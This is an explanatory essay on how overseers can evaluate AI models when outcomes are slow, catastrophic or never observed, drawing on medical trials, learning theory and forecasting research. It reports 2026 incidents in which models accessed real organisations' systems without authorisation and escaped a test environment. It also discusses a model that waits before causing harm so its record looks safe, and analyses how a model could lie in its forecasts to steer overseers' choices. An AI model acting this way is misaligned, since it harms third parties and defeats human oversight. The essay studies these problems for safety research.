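The drugs more than doubled the death rate. Extra heartbeats were a sign of danger, but suppressing them did not remove the danger, and the drugs could themselves trigger fatal rhythms.

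A substitute must therefore do more than correlate with the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict condition in 1989. Let Z be the treatment, S the substitute and T the true outcome. S must be informative about T, and once S is known, the treatment must add nothing further:

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

Patients with the same substitute result must have the same prospects whichever treatment they received. This condition fails if the treatment affects the outcome by any route that bypasses the substitute, as the drugs did in the heart trial.

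Researchers can't confirm this condition from early results alone. They need trials that record both the substitute and the eventual outcome, so they have to wait for that outcome at least once. After that, the substitute can save time on similar treatments, but a new kind of drug may have a side effect that the old ones lacked.

Overseers would face this problem with every new model. Even if first-year defects had predicted the long-term safety of earlier models' plans, a more capable model might lower the defect count in some new way, such as by moving the strain to parts that inspectors rarely open. Training on a substitute is riskier than using one to judge the heart drugs, which nobody had designed to improve the monitor readings at the patients' expense. Training favours whatever raises the score, including plans that raise it without helping the outcome.

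### Simulated hindsight

Another way to get feedback early is to simulate the consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this on chatbots that advise people what to buy. Developers commonly train such chatbots on how satisfied users are at the end of a conversation. In this kind of *foresight evaluation*, the user judges the advice before its consequences occur, so the judgment depends on a guess that the chatbot can influence. In one example, a customer wanted a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three on offer had. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings falsely claimed that two of them did.

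In *hindsight evaluation*, people judge the advice after they have lived through the results. Liang and colleagues replaced the real results with simulated ones, in four steps:

1. The chatbot, which can see a table of the products' features, advises a user who can't.
2. The user chooses a product or buys nothing.
3. A separate model simulates what happens next, such as whether the product meets the user's requirement.
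4. An evaluator sees this outcome and only then rates the advice.

Language models played the user and the evaluator during training as well. The researchers scored each choice by its *true utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, buying an unsuitable product scores −1, and buying a suitable one scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the maximum is 1.

With immediate ratings, one 7-billion-parameter chatbot ended up with nearly perfect satisfaction scores but an average true utility of −0.71. With simulated hindsight, satisfaction was much lower but true utility rose to 0.18. The researchers then tested two versions of an 8-billion-parameter chatbot on 200 people, who learned after buying whether the product met their requirement.

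| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on simulated hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the advice (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the advice, people rated the two chatbots almost equally. Most of the difference appeared only after they learned the outcome, which supports the researchers' case against immediate ratings. The improvement also extended a little beyond shopping. On a set of tests for made-up information, the original model averaged 0.44, the version trained on immediate ratings averaged 0.43, and the version trained with hindsight averaged 0.50.

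The method depends on the simulator never reading the chatbot's conversation. A false claim about 8K resolution then can't change the simulated outcome, so the chatbot gains nothing by making it. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even when the simulator is inaccurate or is the chatbot's own underlying model. In one test they used that smaller model as the simulator, and true utility fell from 0.18 to 0.12 but stayed positive.

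This answers one worry about using a model as the simulator, but others remain. The chatbot still influences what the user does, and if the simulator is too optimistic about some actions, training would reward the chatbot for recommending them, even if it never says anything false. In the shopping experiments such errors were easy to find, because the researchers had written the product table, which recorded whether each television had 8K resolution. Nobody has such a table for the state of a bridge in thirty years, so the evaluator sees only the model's own long-range forecast, presented as an outcome. The forecast's accuracy depends on the same carry-over from short horizons to long ones. The simulator must also show the evaluator any hidden danger it knows about, and the training described here does not check that it does.

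Liang and colleagues acknowledge that simple simulations may not capture long chains of cause and effect. They also give a mathematical result on how much hindsight is enough. It assumes that each later step counts for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. If the evaluator sees N steps of consequences, and rewards per step range from r_min to r_max, the error in comparing two ways of advising is at most

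γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

This limit shrinks quickly as N grows, but it can start large. Suppose each step is a year, yearly rewards lie between 0 and 1, and γ is 0.9. The largest possible difference between two ways of advising is then 10. With five years of hindsight, the error can still be as large as 5.3, and it takes about twenty years to reduce that maximum to 1.1. These figures assume that the evaluator sees accurate consequences, so a simulator's mistakes would add to the error.

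## Harm that ends the chance to learn

Some facts come to light only through the harm that overseers want to prevent, and that harm can be permanent. Suppose a model knows that a software update will let an intruder lock engineers out of a country's power stations for good. Overseers who install the update and wait will find out that it was unsafe, but by then they may have no way to use that knowledge. Every training loop described above works only if someone can still score the forecast, update the model and try again.

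### When mistakes stay small

Christiano's 2021 post on the low-stakes setting describes when people can safely learn from an AI system's mistakes. In this setting, no small number of decisions matters much, so people care only about the system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This rules out systems that can quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If a system tries to do either, developers have time to retrain it on that behaviour before anything irreversible happens.

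Christiano turns this into a target that uses three quantities:

- T is the number of decisions the model makes.
- ρ is the most that any one decision can cost, assuming that the model behaves well from then on.
- k is the delay before retraining, counted in decisions.

Christiano aims for the model's total loss, relative to a model that always does what people want, to be of order ρk√T. The square root comes from a standard result about learners that update as they go. Because they keep improving, their total relative loss grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The result applies here because the losses from individual decisions add up to the whole gap between the two models.

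Ignoring constants, the bound works out like this:

| Most one decision can cost (ρ) | Delay (k) | Decisions (T) | Bound on total loss | Everything at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 | 100 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

In the first row, the model loses at most a tenth of what is at stake. If the delay is ten times as long, the bound no longer rules out losing everything. Making up for that delay takes a run with a hundred times as many decisions. In the last row, the model can lose everything in a single decision, and the bound is useless even though developers retrain after every decision.

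The bound is a target that hasn't been proved for real systems. The standard result requires a mathematically convenient kind of loss function that neural networks don't have, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them on informal grounds. The argument also assumes that developers can calculate how good each decision was. He concedes that they can't, partly because the best decision may depend on facts that give no feedback for years. So even when every mistake is small, overseers still need a training signal that rewards the right things. One reader of the post pointed out that the model can adapt gradually to new situations only because the training signal, rather than the model, has to generalise to them.

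Small mistakes can also add up to a disaster. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny steps over thousands of days. No single decision matters much, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can get steadily worse without anyone seeing why. Retraining doesn't help if nobody recognises the individual decisions as mistakes.

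A later commenter on the post was much more hopeful, and thought existing techniques were good enough to "declare victory" on the low-stakes problem, though without anything close to a formal proof. The commenter does not name the techniques or explain how they would catch a decline that people can't understand. The commenter also notes that many AI risk scenarios involve a deceptive system that changes the world abruptly and irreversibly, but does not address this harder half of the problem.

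### Traps

Learning theorists have studied irreversible mistakes in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards. *AIXIjs* (2017), a guide to software for simulating such agents, defines a *trap* as a state with very low reward and no way out. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example called "Heaven or Hell". An agent must choose between two actions without knowing which one leads to high reward forever and which leads to low reward forever. It can find out by trying one, but it can't undo the result.

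Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake, or that someone resets it from time to time. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) dropped that assumption in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They studied agents with *strong asymptotic optimality*, meaning that in any environment a computer could simulate, the agent eventually does about as well as possible from wherever it then is. This standard is lenient. An agent in a trap meets it automatically, because all its options there are equally bad and any choice is therefore optimal.

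Even so, the guarantee dooms the agent, for the following reason:

1. Take anything the agent could do repeatedly, such as entering a certain room. Suppose it has done this a hundred times and then stops for good.
2. There is a possible environment that looks exactly like the real one so far, but in which the hundred-and-first visit brings the highest reward forever.
3. The agent's experience can't rule this environment out. If it never goes back, it falls short of the best possible result there, which breaks the guarantee.
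4. So the agent must keep going back. The same reasoning applies to every course of action that remains open to it.
5. If some course of action has at least a small probability ε of destroying the agent each time, its chance of surviving n attempts is at most (1 − ε)^n, which shrinks towards zero.

With ε at 1%, the agent has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 attempts. It can escape only if the dangerous action stops being available. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because an advanced agent that can't do anything dangerous can't do much at all. The proof assumes that the real environment doesn't offer near-perfect rewards forever, since an agent with such rewards could stop exploring. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) had already stated the dilemma: "Either the agent gets caught in a trap or it is not asymptotically optimal."

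One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether jumping from high enough would let a person fly. The child thought this was unlikely and never tested it, but was bothered that the question would go unanswered.

Human overseers differ from these agents because they already know a lot of physics and history, and they don't need to do well in every environment a computer could simulate. The theorem therefore doesn't show that learning from outcomes is always fatal, but it does count against the hopeful argument's conclusion that later observation can check *all* of a model's safety-relevant knowledge. A learner that insists on settling every question by observing what happens will eventually try something it cannot survive, while a more cautious learner will leave some questions open. Cohen and colleagues mention AIXI, an idealised agent that always does what is best according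 to its current beliefs. They consider it reasonable that AIXI may at some point decide exploring is no longer worth the risk, though it would then never learn the results of what it chose not to try.

### Asking someone who knows

People avoid most traps because someone warns them. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) worked out when a mentor's help is enough for a learning agent to avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to keep the product of these probabilities high, because small risks accumulate. An agent with a 99.99% chance of avoiding catastrophe in each round has only a 37% chance of avoiding it for 10,000 rounds.

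Their positive result rests on three assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy. It need not be perfect, but the result only compares the agent with the mentor, so a dangerous mentor makes a dangerous agent.
- What the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Formally, the loss in safety is at most a constant times the distance between the two situations.
- The mentor's policy belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough for an ordinary learning algorithm to learn when no catastrophe is possible.

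The algorithm mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy, but asks for help when the current situation is too far from any in which the mentor took the action it is about to take. Following the best guess keeps mistakes rare, and asking for help limits the harm each mistake can do. As the number of decisions grows, the agent's *total* risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's shrinks towards zero, and so does the share of decisions on which it asks for help.

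Without the third assumption, an agent that asks the mentor for help less and less often is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor could have avoided one for sure. Plaut, Zhu and Russell show this by dividing the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action. The agent learns nothing about the other sections from advice about one, so it must guess in most of them.

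The good case can also be slow. If n numbers describe each situation, the proven bounds are roughly T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) questions and T^(−1/(2n+1)) added risk, leaving out constants and logarithms. Over a million decisions, the bounds are:

| Numbers describing a situation | Questions to the mentor | Added risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | about 720,000 | about 0.5 |

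These are worst-case limits, and a real agent might do much better. But describing what a language model faces would take far more than ten numbers, so the proof gives little practical assurance about language models. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends the approach to agents that must also earn rewards, in worlds that never reset and never repeat a situation. The average shortfall per decision still goes to zero, and so does the rate at which the agent asks for help.

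Neither agent gets past the trap by waiting. In the 2024 model, the agent never observes how risky its actions were, so it learns about danger only from the mentor, who must already know what is safe. In the SmartVault, the system can think of plans that the owner can't evaluate, and the system has the dangerous knowledge that the owner lacks.

Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, called Mentee, that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, it does at least as well as the mentor and stops needing help. The researchers considered letting the mentor veto dangerous actions instead, and agreed that this would be better if the mentor could recognise the danger. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions simply because it is complicated and unfamiliar, without knowing that it is dangerous. Such a mentor is safe to copy but unreliable at judging someone else's plans, which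 is the job of an overseer who approves or rejects a model's proposals.

### What a clean record can show

Overseers might instead let the model act and be reassured by a long run without disasters. If a system's failure rate is p, the probability that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3, so after n trials without a failure, overseers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

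If a system completes 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit on its failure rate is one in a thousand. That result is still compatible with about a thousand failures over the next million cases. To lower the limit to one in a million, overseers need three million trials without a failure, all under the conditions the system will meet in use.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) estimated that autonomous vehicles would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate their reliability in terms of deaths and injuries. This would have taken the test fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years. The American death rate was then about 1.1 per 100 million miles. By the 3/n rule, a fleet would need to drive around 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. After 10 million miles without a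 death, its death rate could still be about 27 times theirs.

Ten years later, one company has driven enough miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, reports more than 270 million driverless miles in five American metropolitan areas up to the end of June 2026. By its analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. That is 841 fewer crashes, which implies about 185 instead of about 1,025. Waymo also estimates a 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse. In its own study of four cities, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a reduction of 68% per mile in crashes that people would normally report to the police (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The institute also thinks the federal system for monitoring automated vehicles needs improvement.

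Kalra and Paddock argued that nobody could drive enough miles *before* selling rides to the public. Waiting still worked for Waymo, because it collected much of its evidence while carrying passengers. It could do this because a crash hurts a few people at most, and the company can then study the recording and change the software. In Christiano's terms, ρ was small compared with everything at stake. Not everyone would call this low-stakes. Plaut and colleagues use a car crash as an example of a catastrophe, because no amount of good driving afterwards makes up for it. They are right about the victims, but the important thing for the people trying to learn is that they could keep learning after a crash.

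The evidence is also much better for injuries than for deaths, because injuries are more common. At the human death rate, we would expect only about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few to measure a difference with any precision. For AI systems too, we would have the least data on the worst outcomes.

One objection to this arithmetic is that nobody starts from complete ignorance. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list by a researcher who had revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem, argues that developers take many precautions before a car reaches the road, so the better question is how much safe driving adds to the confidence they already have. The researcher still found that strong claims are hard to prove, and that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on prior confidence. Overseers lack that prior confidence in an AI model whose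 plans nobody can fully check.

### Learning from near misses

An optimist can reply that a system capable of causing a disaster will probably cause lesser harm first, and that overseers can learn from that harm. The best recent example is a series of incidents at AI companies in 2026.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of the models' hacking ability. Nine days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* added a fourth Claude case. In all four of Anthropic's cases, the model had been told in its prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration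 had left the connection open.

Developers learned a lot from these cases. Anthropic built tests that recreate parts of them and of incidents at other companies, and ran eight models through the main test. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Anthropic also found a probable contributing cause. When training the final version of Mythos 5, it had left out some exercises that reward a model for respecting boundaries, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

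This case fits the hopeful argument in outline, because people noticed that something had gone wrong and the next models behaved better, but the details are less reassuring.

Nobody noticed the incidents at the time. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the fourth incident, which happened in January, was not found until August. A scan of 481 million transcripts then found nothing else as serious. The incidents could be found later because full records existed and, as far as Anthropic could tell, the models had not tried to hide what they did.

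Knowing the outcome also wasn't enough to explain it. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased towards that belief despite considerable evidence against it. The diagnosis changed because of further work, such as rerunning a model from points in the transcript with altered evidence. Mythos 5 continued the attack when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

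Reruns also showed that a single outcome can mislead. In one incident, an internal research model realised that it was attacking a real system and stopped, but in most of the reruns it carried on. Overseers who had scored only the observed outcome would have rewarded the model for restraint it usually did not show.

It is also uncertain how widely the fixes apply. In the recreated test, the models took severely harmful actions only in runs where they described something about the situation as fake. This time the situation was fake, so Anthropic is unsure how well the lower rates predict behaviour in the real world. Its audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe, and they had never included an exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no legitimate solution. Anthropic calls the incidents "valuable warning shots" and thinks current training methods will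 probably fix these particular failures, but it says that making much more powerful models reliably safe is an unsolved problem.

Overseers can learn from near misses about the kinds of failure that also happen on a small scale. A model that attacks whatever it can reach will sometimes reach a minor target first. A model that waits until it can succeed gives no such warning, and its record looks the same as a safe model's from the outside. The 2026 incidents are good evidence about recklessness but provide little evidence about whether a model would wait.

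### Estimating rare behaviour in advance

Overseers can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is before it happens. A model's answers to the same request vary, so a request it almost always refuses may still have a small probability of producing something dangerous. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these probabilities to predict failures.

If every request has a one-in-100,000 chance of a bad answer, a developer who tries 1,000 requests once each will see no failures 99% of the time, yet a million requests will almost certainly produce at least one. Jones and colleagues therefore measure each request's probability of a bad answer, either by calculating how likely the model is to produce a particular bad answer or by sampling many answers. They then look at the few riskiest requests and how the risk grows as the sample of requests gets larger.

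The growth tends to follow a regular pattern. Write the probability for the riskiest request as 10 to the power of minus some number. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks that number by about the same factor. In a simplified example, the factor is two-thirds:

| Requests | Number in the exponent | Probability for the riskiest request | |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.01% | measured |
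| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% | forecast |

The real method fits a line to the ten riskiest requests in the sample. It relies on extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

To test their method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for each of 19 dangerous chemical or biological substances and used small samples to forecast the results of large ones. When they used 900 requests to forecast the results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings in which they predicted the riskiest request, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a standard curve to the whole sample. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates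 because they make a model look safer than it is.

They also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying information to outside systems, varying the instructions that gave the model a role such as sales assistant or medical adviser. When no instruction in the small sample had raised the probability of the bad choice above 0.5, the forecast of its highest probability was off by 0.14 on average. The researchers caution that such answers may not reflect what a model does in open-ended situations.

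This is progress on the 3/n problem, because a developer can learn something from a test with no failures, without anyone getting hurt. But a forecast counts as accurate if it is within a factor of ten, so an accurate forecast of 1% could mean anything from 0.1% to 10%. The experiments also extended to at most a thousand times the original sample size, while popular models answer billions of requests.

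Two further limits matter more for overseers. The forecasts assume that real requests come from the same distribution as test requests, but Jones and colleagues point out that attackers adapt and that people put models to new uses. Anthropic's tests included none of the conditions behind the 2026 incidents, so no extrapolation from those tests would have covered them. The method also needs a person or program that can recognise a bad answer on sight. That is feasible for a recipe containing a telltale ingredient, but a plan with hidden harm would be counted as safe, and the forecast would be based on that wrong count.

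## Facts that are never observed

Some facts never produce an outcome that anyone can observe. In contrast, slow outcomes can be observed eventually, and the survivors of a disaster at least learn that something was unsafe. Overseers will mostly encounter unobservable facts as *counterfactual claims*, which concern what would have happened under a condition that did not occur. For example, if a model warns against a plan and the overseers reject the plan, they never see what it would have done.

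### One decision, one outcome

Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Suppose a fourth-grade pupil can spend a year on either a new arithmetic course or the standard one. The effect of the new course on this pupil is

(test score after the new course) − (test score after the standard course).

The pupil takes only one of the courses, so one of the scores never exists and nobody can observe the difference.

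Holland thought people could still learn about causes. In a laboratory, a scientist can assume that a piece of equipment behaves today as it did yesterday, then change one thing and compare. This is how most people learn what a light switch does. The assumption is often very plausible, but nobody can test it fully, because a full test would need the missing observation. With pupils or patients, researchers instead assign people to the two conditions at random and subtract one group's average from the other's to estimate the average effect.

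Overseers can save a copy of an AI model, restore it and give it different instructions, and the restored copy has no memory of the earlier run. Anthropic did this in its reruns after the 2026 incidents. Overseers can therefore test many counterfactual claims about a model's own behaviour, but they can't restore the rest of the world. If a model advised a central bank, they can rerun the model but can't observe how the economy would have changed had the bank received different advice.

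For everything outside the model, then, overseers depend on averages, and averages leave a lot open. Suppose researchers give a drug to a random half of a large group of patients. Half of the treated patients recover, and so do half of the untreated ones. Two very different populations would produce this result:

| Type of patient | Nobody is affected | Everybody is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Recovers with or without the drug | 50% | 0% |
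| Recovers in neither case | 50% | 0% |
| Recovers only with the drug | 0% | 50% |
| Recovers only without the drug | 0% | 50% |
| **Recovery rate with the drug** | 50% | 50% |
| **Recovery rate without the drug** | 50% | 50% |

A larger trial wouldn't help distinguish the two populations, because their expected recovery rates are the same at any trial size. If a patient took the drug and died, the drug made no difference in the left-hand population but killed the patient in the right-hand one.

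Trials are more informative when the averages differ. If 90% of patients recover with a drug and 10% without it, the drug helps at least 80% and harms at most 10%. *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit* (2023) works out such limits for more complicated studies. But finding the exact share of patients who benefit requires what the paper calls "strong, untestable assumptions". For instance, if doctors could assume that the drug never harms anyone, the 50–50 result would mean that it affects nobody, but no trial of the drug could confirm that assumption.

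### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers. The lowest layer covers what people see, the second covers what happens if they do something, and the highest covers what would have happened if they had acted differently. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the layers with an invented population in which some patients have a natural resistance to a disease. A drug helps these patients and harms the others, and doctors mostly give it to the patients it helps.

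| Layer | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | How many treated and untreated patients survive? | 74% and 32% |
| Doing | How many would survive if everyone took the drug, or if no one did? | 25% and 40% |
| Imagining | Of the untreated patients who died, how many would the drug have saved? | 2% |

Hospital records make the drug look excellent, and an experiment would show that it does harm on average, but neither would reveal the 2%. Bareinboim and colleagues can calculate that figure only because they wrote the equations that determine who survives. A doctor can't bring the dead patients back and treat them. *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) points out that nobody can rerun an experiment on people who took a drug to see how they would have done without it.

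The main result of Bareinboim and colleagues, the *causal hierarchy theorem*, is that data from a lower layer are almost never enough to answer every question at a higher one. Here "almost never" means that a causal system drawn at random, from any smooth distribution over such systems, has zero probability of being one in which experiments can answer all counterfactual questions. More data and computing power don't change this. There are exceptions, such as a system in which one variable copies another.

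The theorem allows for a good deal of counterfactual knowledge. Experimental data can answer some questions at the top layer, as the 90% and 10% example shows, and the researchers stress that people can often answer others by adding assumptions about how a system works. But this is a problem for the hopeful argument. A model might know the mechanism of a disease well enough to identify who would have survived. Another model might be wrong about this and still predict the result of every possible experiment equally well, so overseers who score both models on outcomes would give them the same score.

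Experiments also can't check counterfactual claims about conditions that nobody can create in practice, a limit Christiano built into his definition of accessible information. For example, overseers may want to know what a model would do with a real opportunity to seize its developer's computers. They can stage a fake opportunity, but the model may treat it as fake, and a real one would create the danger they want to avoid.

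### Whether averages are enough

An optimist can reply that overseers can use averages to decide which drug to use, without knowing which patients it saved. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, go further and argue that trying to avoid harm to individuals can lead doctors to rank treatments in a circle. They imagine three ways of treating latent tuberculosis, an infection that isn't yet causing illness, and score the results from 1 for death to 6 for a cure without side effects.

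| Treatment | Results (score) | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/6 die (1); 5/6 still have the latent infection (4) | 3.5 |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant infection (2); 1/2 recover with side effects (5) | 3.5 |
| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop a less resistant infection (3); 1/6 recover without side effects (6) | 3.5 |

Suppose a doctor changes treatment whenever at least as many patients would gain as lose. Trials would show that between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with none, so the doctor switches to strong antibiotics. The same range do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones, so the doctor switches again. But between 2/3 and 5/6 do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics, so most patients end up worse off than if they had not been treated, although each switch followed the rule. Comparing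 average scores can't produce such a circle, and here the averages are tied.

This is a good answer for decisions that people make many times. An overseer choosing between two methods of testing software can use each on a few hundred updates and keep the better one, without learning which faulty updates the other method would have caught. The answer is weaker for a one-time decision, such as whether to hand a country's power grid over to an AI system, because there is no group to average over. Averages also require overseers to try every option. If they always follow a model's advice, they collect no data on the options they reject.

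### Advice that nobody can score

Suppose overseers must choose between action A, which succeeds with probability 0.5, and action B, which succeeds with probability 0.1. They ask a model to forecast both probabilities, take the action with the higher forecast, and score the model by the Brier loss on its forecast for that action.

| | Honest forecasts | False forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for A | 0.5 | 0 |
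| Forecast for B | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Action taken | A | B |
| Chance of success | 50% | 10% |
| Model's expected loss | 0.25 | 0.09 |

The model gets a much better score by lying. Even an honest forecaster can't avoid the p(1 − p) part of the Brier loss, which is largest for a coin toss and small for a near-certainty. The model therefore gains by steering overseers towards an action with a predictable result, which here is usually failure. The overseers never take A, so they never score the false forecast. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a similar example, adapted from a 2010 paper by Othman and Sandholm.

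The overseers' records would make this model look excellent, because B succeeds 10% of the time, as the model predicted. The model can't gain by exaggerating B's chances instead. If it gave B a 60% chance, the overseers would take B and the model's expected loss would be 0.34. This kind of scoring therefore penalizes a model for overstating an option's chances, but not for understating them so severely that the option is ruled out.

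A model that learns only from past events, like those in most forecasting experiments, has no decision to influence. The incentive appears when overseers train a model on the results of decisions it advised on, as the hopeful argument requires.

Overseers might try to catch bad advice by listening to a second model. *Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (Babichenko, 2026) studied a similar contest between a government that makes decisions and an opposition that recommends alternatives. The public sees only the results of the government's decisions. One side is better informed, and each cares only about winning the contest. Babichenko asked whether the public could identify the better-informed side by scoring each round and averaging the scores.

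A test can identify the better-informed side if both sides commit to their choices at the same time. No such test works in general if one side sees the other's choice before making its own. Even the tests that work can lead to worse decisions, because a government that wants to pass won't always choose what is best for the public. With two options, no test of this kind can both identify the better-informed side and guarantee more than half the benefit of the best decisions, and a government could get half by choosing at random. Comparing forecasters doesn't involve this trade-off, because the tests that find the better forecaster typically also reward accurate forecasts.

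### Choosing at random

Economists and computer scientists met the two-action problem when they designed *decision markets*, in which traders forecast the result of each possible action and someone then acts on the forecasts. An early proposal was to run a separate market for each action and cancel the bets on any action not taken. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, show how a trader could profit from lying in such a market. Suppose a company will invest in either solar or wind power. The market forecasts are a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and a 2/5 chance for wind. The last trader knows that solar's chance is really 1/3 and that the wind forecast is right.

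If the trader corrects only the solar figure, the company chooses wind, and the trader earns nothing because they did not improve the wind forecast. If the trader also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar, and the trader earns 2/9 of a point for the better solar forecast. The company has made the worse investment, and the market never tests the lie about wind.

The remedy is to give every action some chance of being the one taken, and to divide each score by that chance. In the two-action example, suppose the overseers take the action with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other action 10% of the time. The model's expected losses are:

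| Overseers' method | Honest forecasts | False forecast for A |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the favourite | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Take the other action 10% of the time | 0.234 | 0.131 |
| The same, with each loss divided by the action's chance | 0.34 | 0.59 |

Random choice alone isn't enough, since the model still does better by lying in the middle row. The division makes honesty the better choice, because a loss on an action with a 10% chance of being chosen now counts ten times. On average, the model faces the same losses as if the overseers tried both actions every time. Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students will prepare for every question only if the assistant might mark any of them and gives more weight to those less likely to be marked.

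They also prove that overseers can't avoid the randomness. If an action has no chance of being taken, a forecaster's expected score is the same whatever it predicts about that action, so the score can't reward a truthful prediction. Overseers can make the chance of taking an inferior action as small as they like, but not zero, so they will sometimes take the worst option.

Occasionally choosing actions at random is acceptable for most business decisions, but not when one of the actions could destroy the power grid. If overseers give that action a one-in-a-million chance each time, they have a 63% chance of taking it at least once in a million decisions. They would learn almost nothing until they took it, and would then have to multiply a single loss by a million. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, likewise objects that people often can't commit to taking a sufficiently bad action at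 random, and that very small probabilities require enormous amounts of training data. Hudson's solution has several forecasters compete, and belongs with the methods in "Predictions a model can make come true".

When a model warns that a plan would be catastrophic, sensible overseers reject the plan, so the warning is never tested. They can't tell an honest warning from a false one that the model gave because it preferred another plan. If the model falsely assured them that the plan was safe, they would find out only when the catastrophe happened.

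Overseers can sometimes score a rejected option without trying it. If a model advises someone to leave an umbrella at home and the person takes it anyway, overseers can still judge the advice by whether it rains. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026) proposes scoring recommendations this way, against an external fact that becomes known whichever action people choose. The method works when the decision doesn't affect that fact and when people who learn the fact can tell how good each action would be. Small investors can use it because they can look up the price of a share they decided not to buy, but overseers of the power grid can't, because the grid's later condition depends on what they do.

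### Paying the model for results

Overseers could also ask the model only which action to take, instead of asking it to forecast the outcome of every option. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* works out what overseers can learn this way if they always follow the recommendation. Its solution is in effect to give or sell the adviser, here the model, shares in the project, so that the adviser gains if the project succeeds.

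In the two-action example, let a share pay 1 if the chosen action succeeds and 0 if it fails. The overseers offer shares at every price from 0 to 1, and the model buys all those that cost less than it expects them to pay. As a scoring rule, this means that a model which states a success probability q receives

qy − q²/2,

where y is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the model recommends A and honestly reports 0.5, its expected score is 0.125. Recommending B and reporting 0.1 earns only 0.005. The model now does best by recommending the better action and stating its true chance of success.

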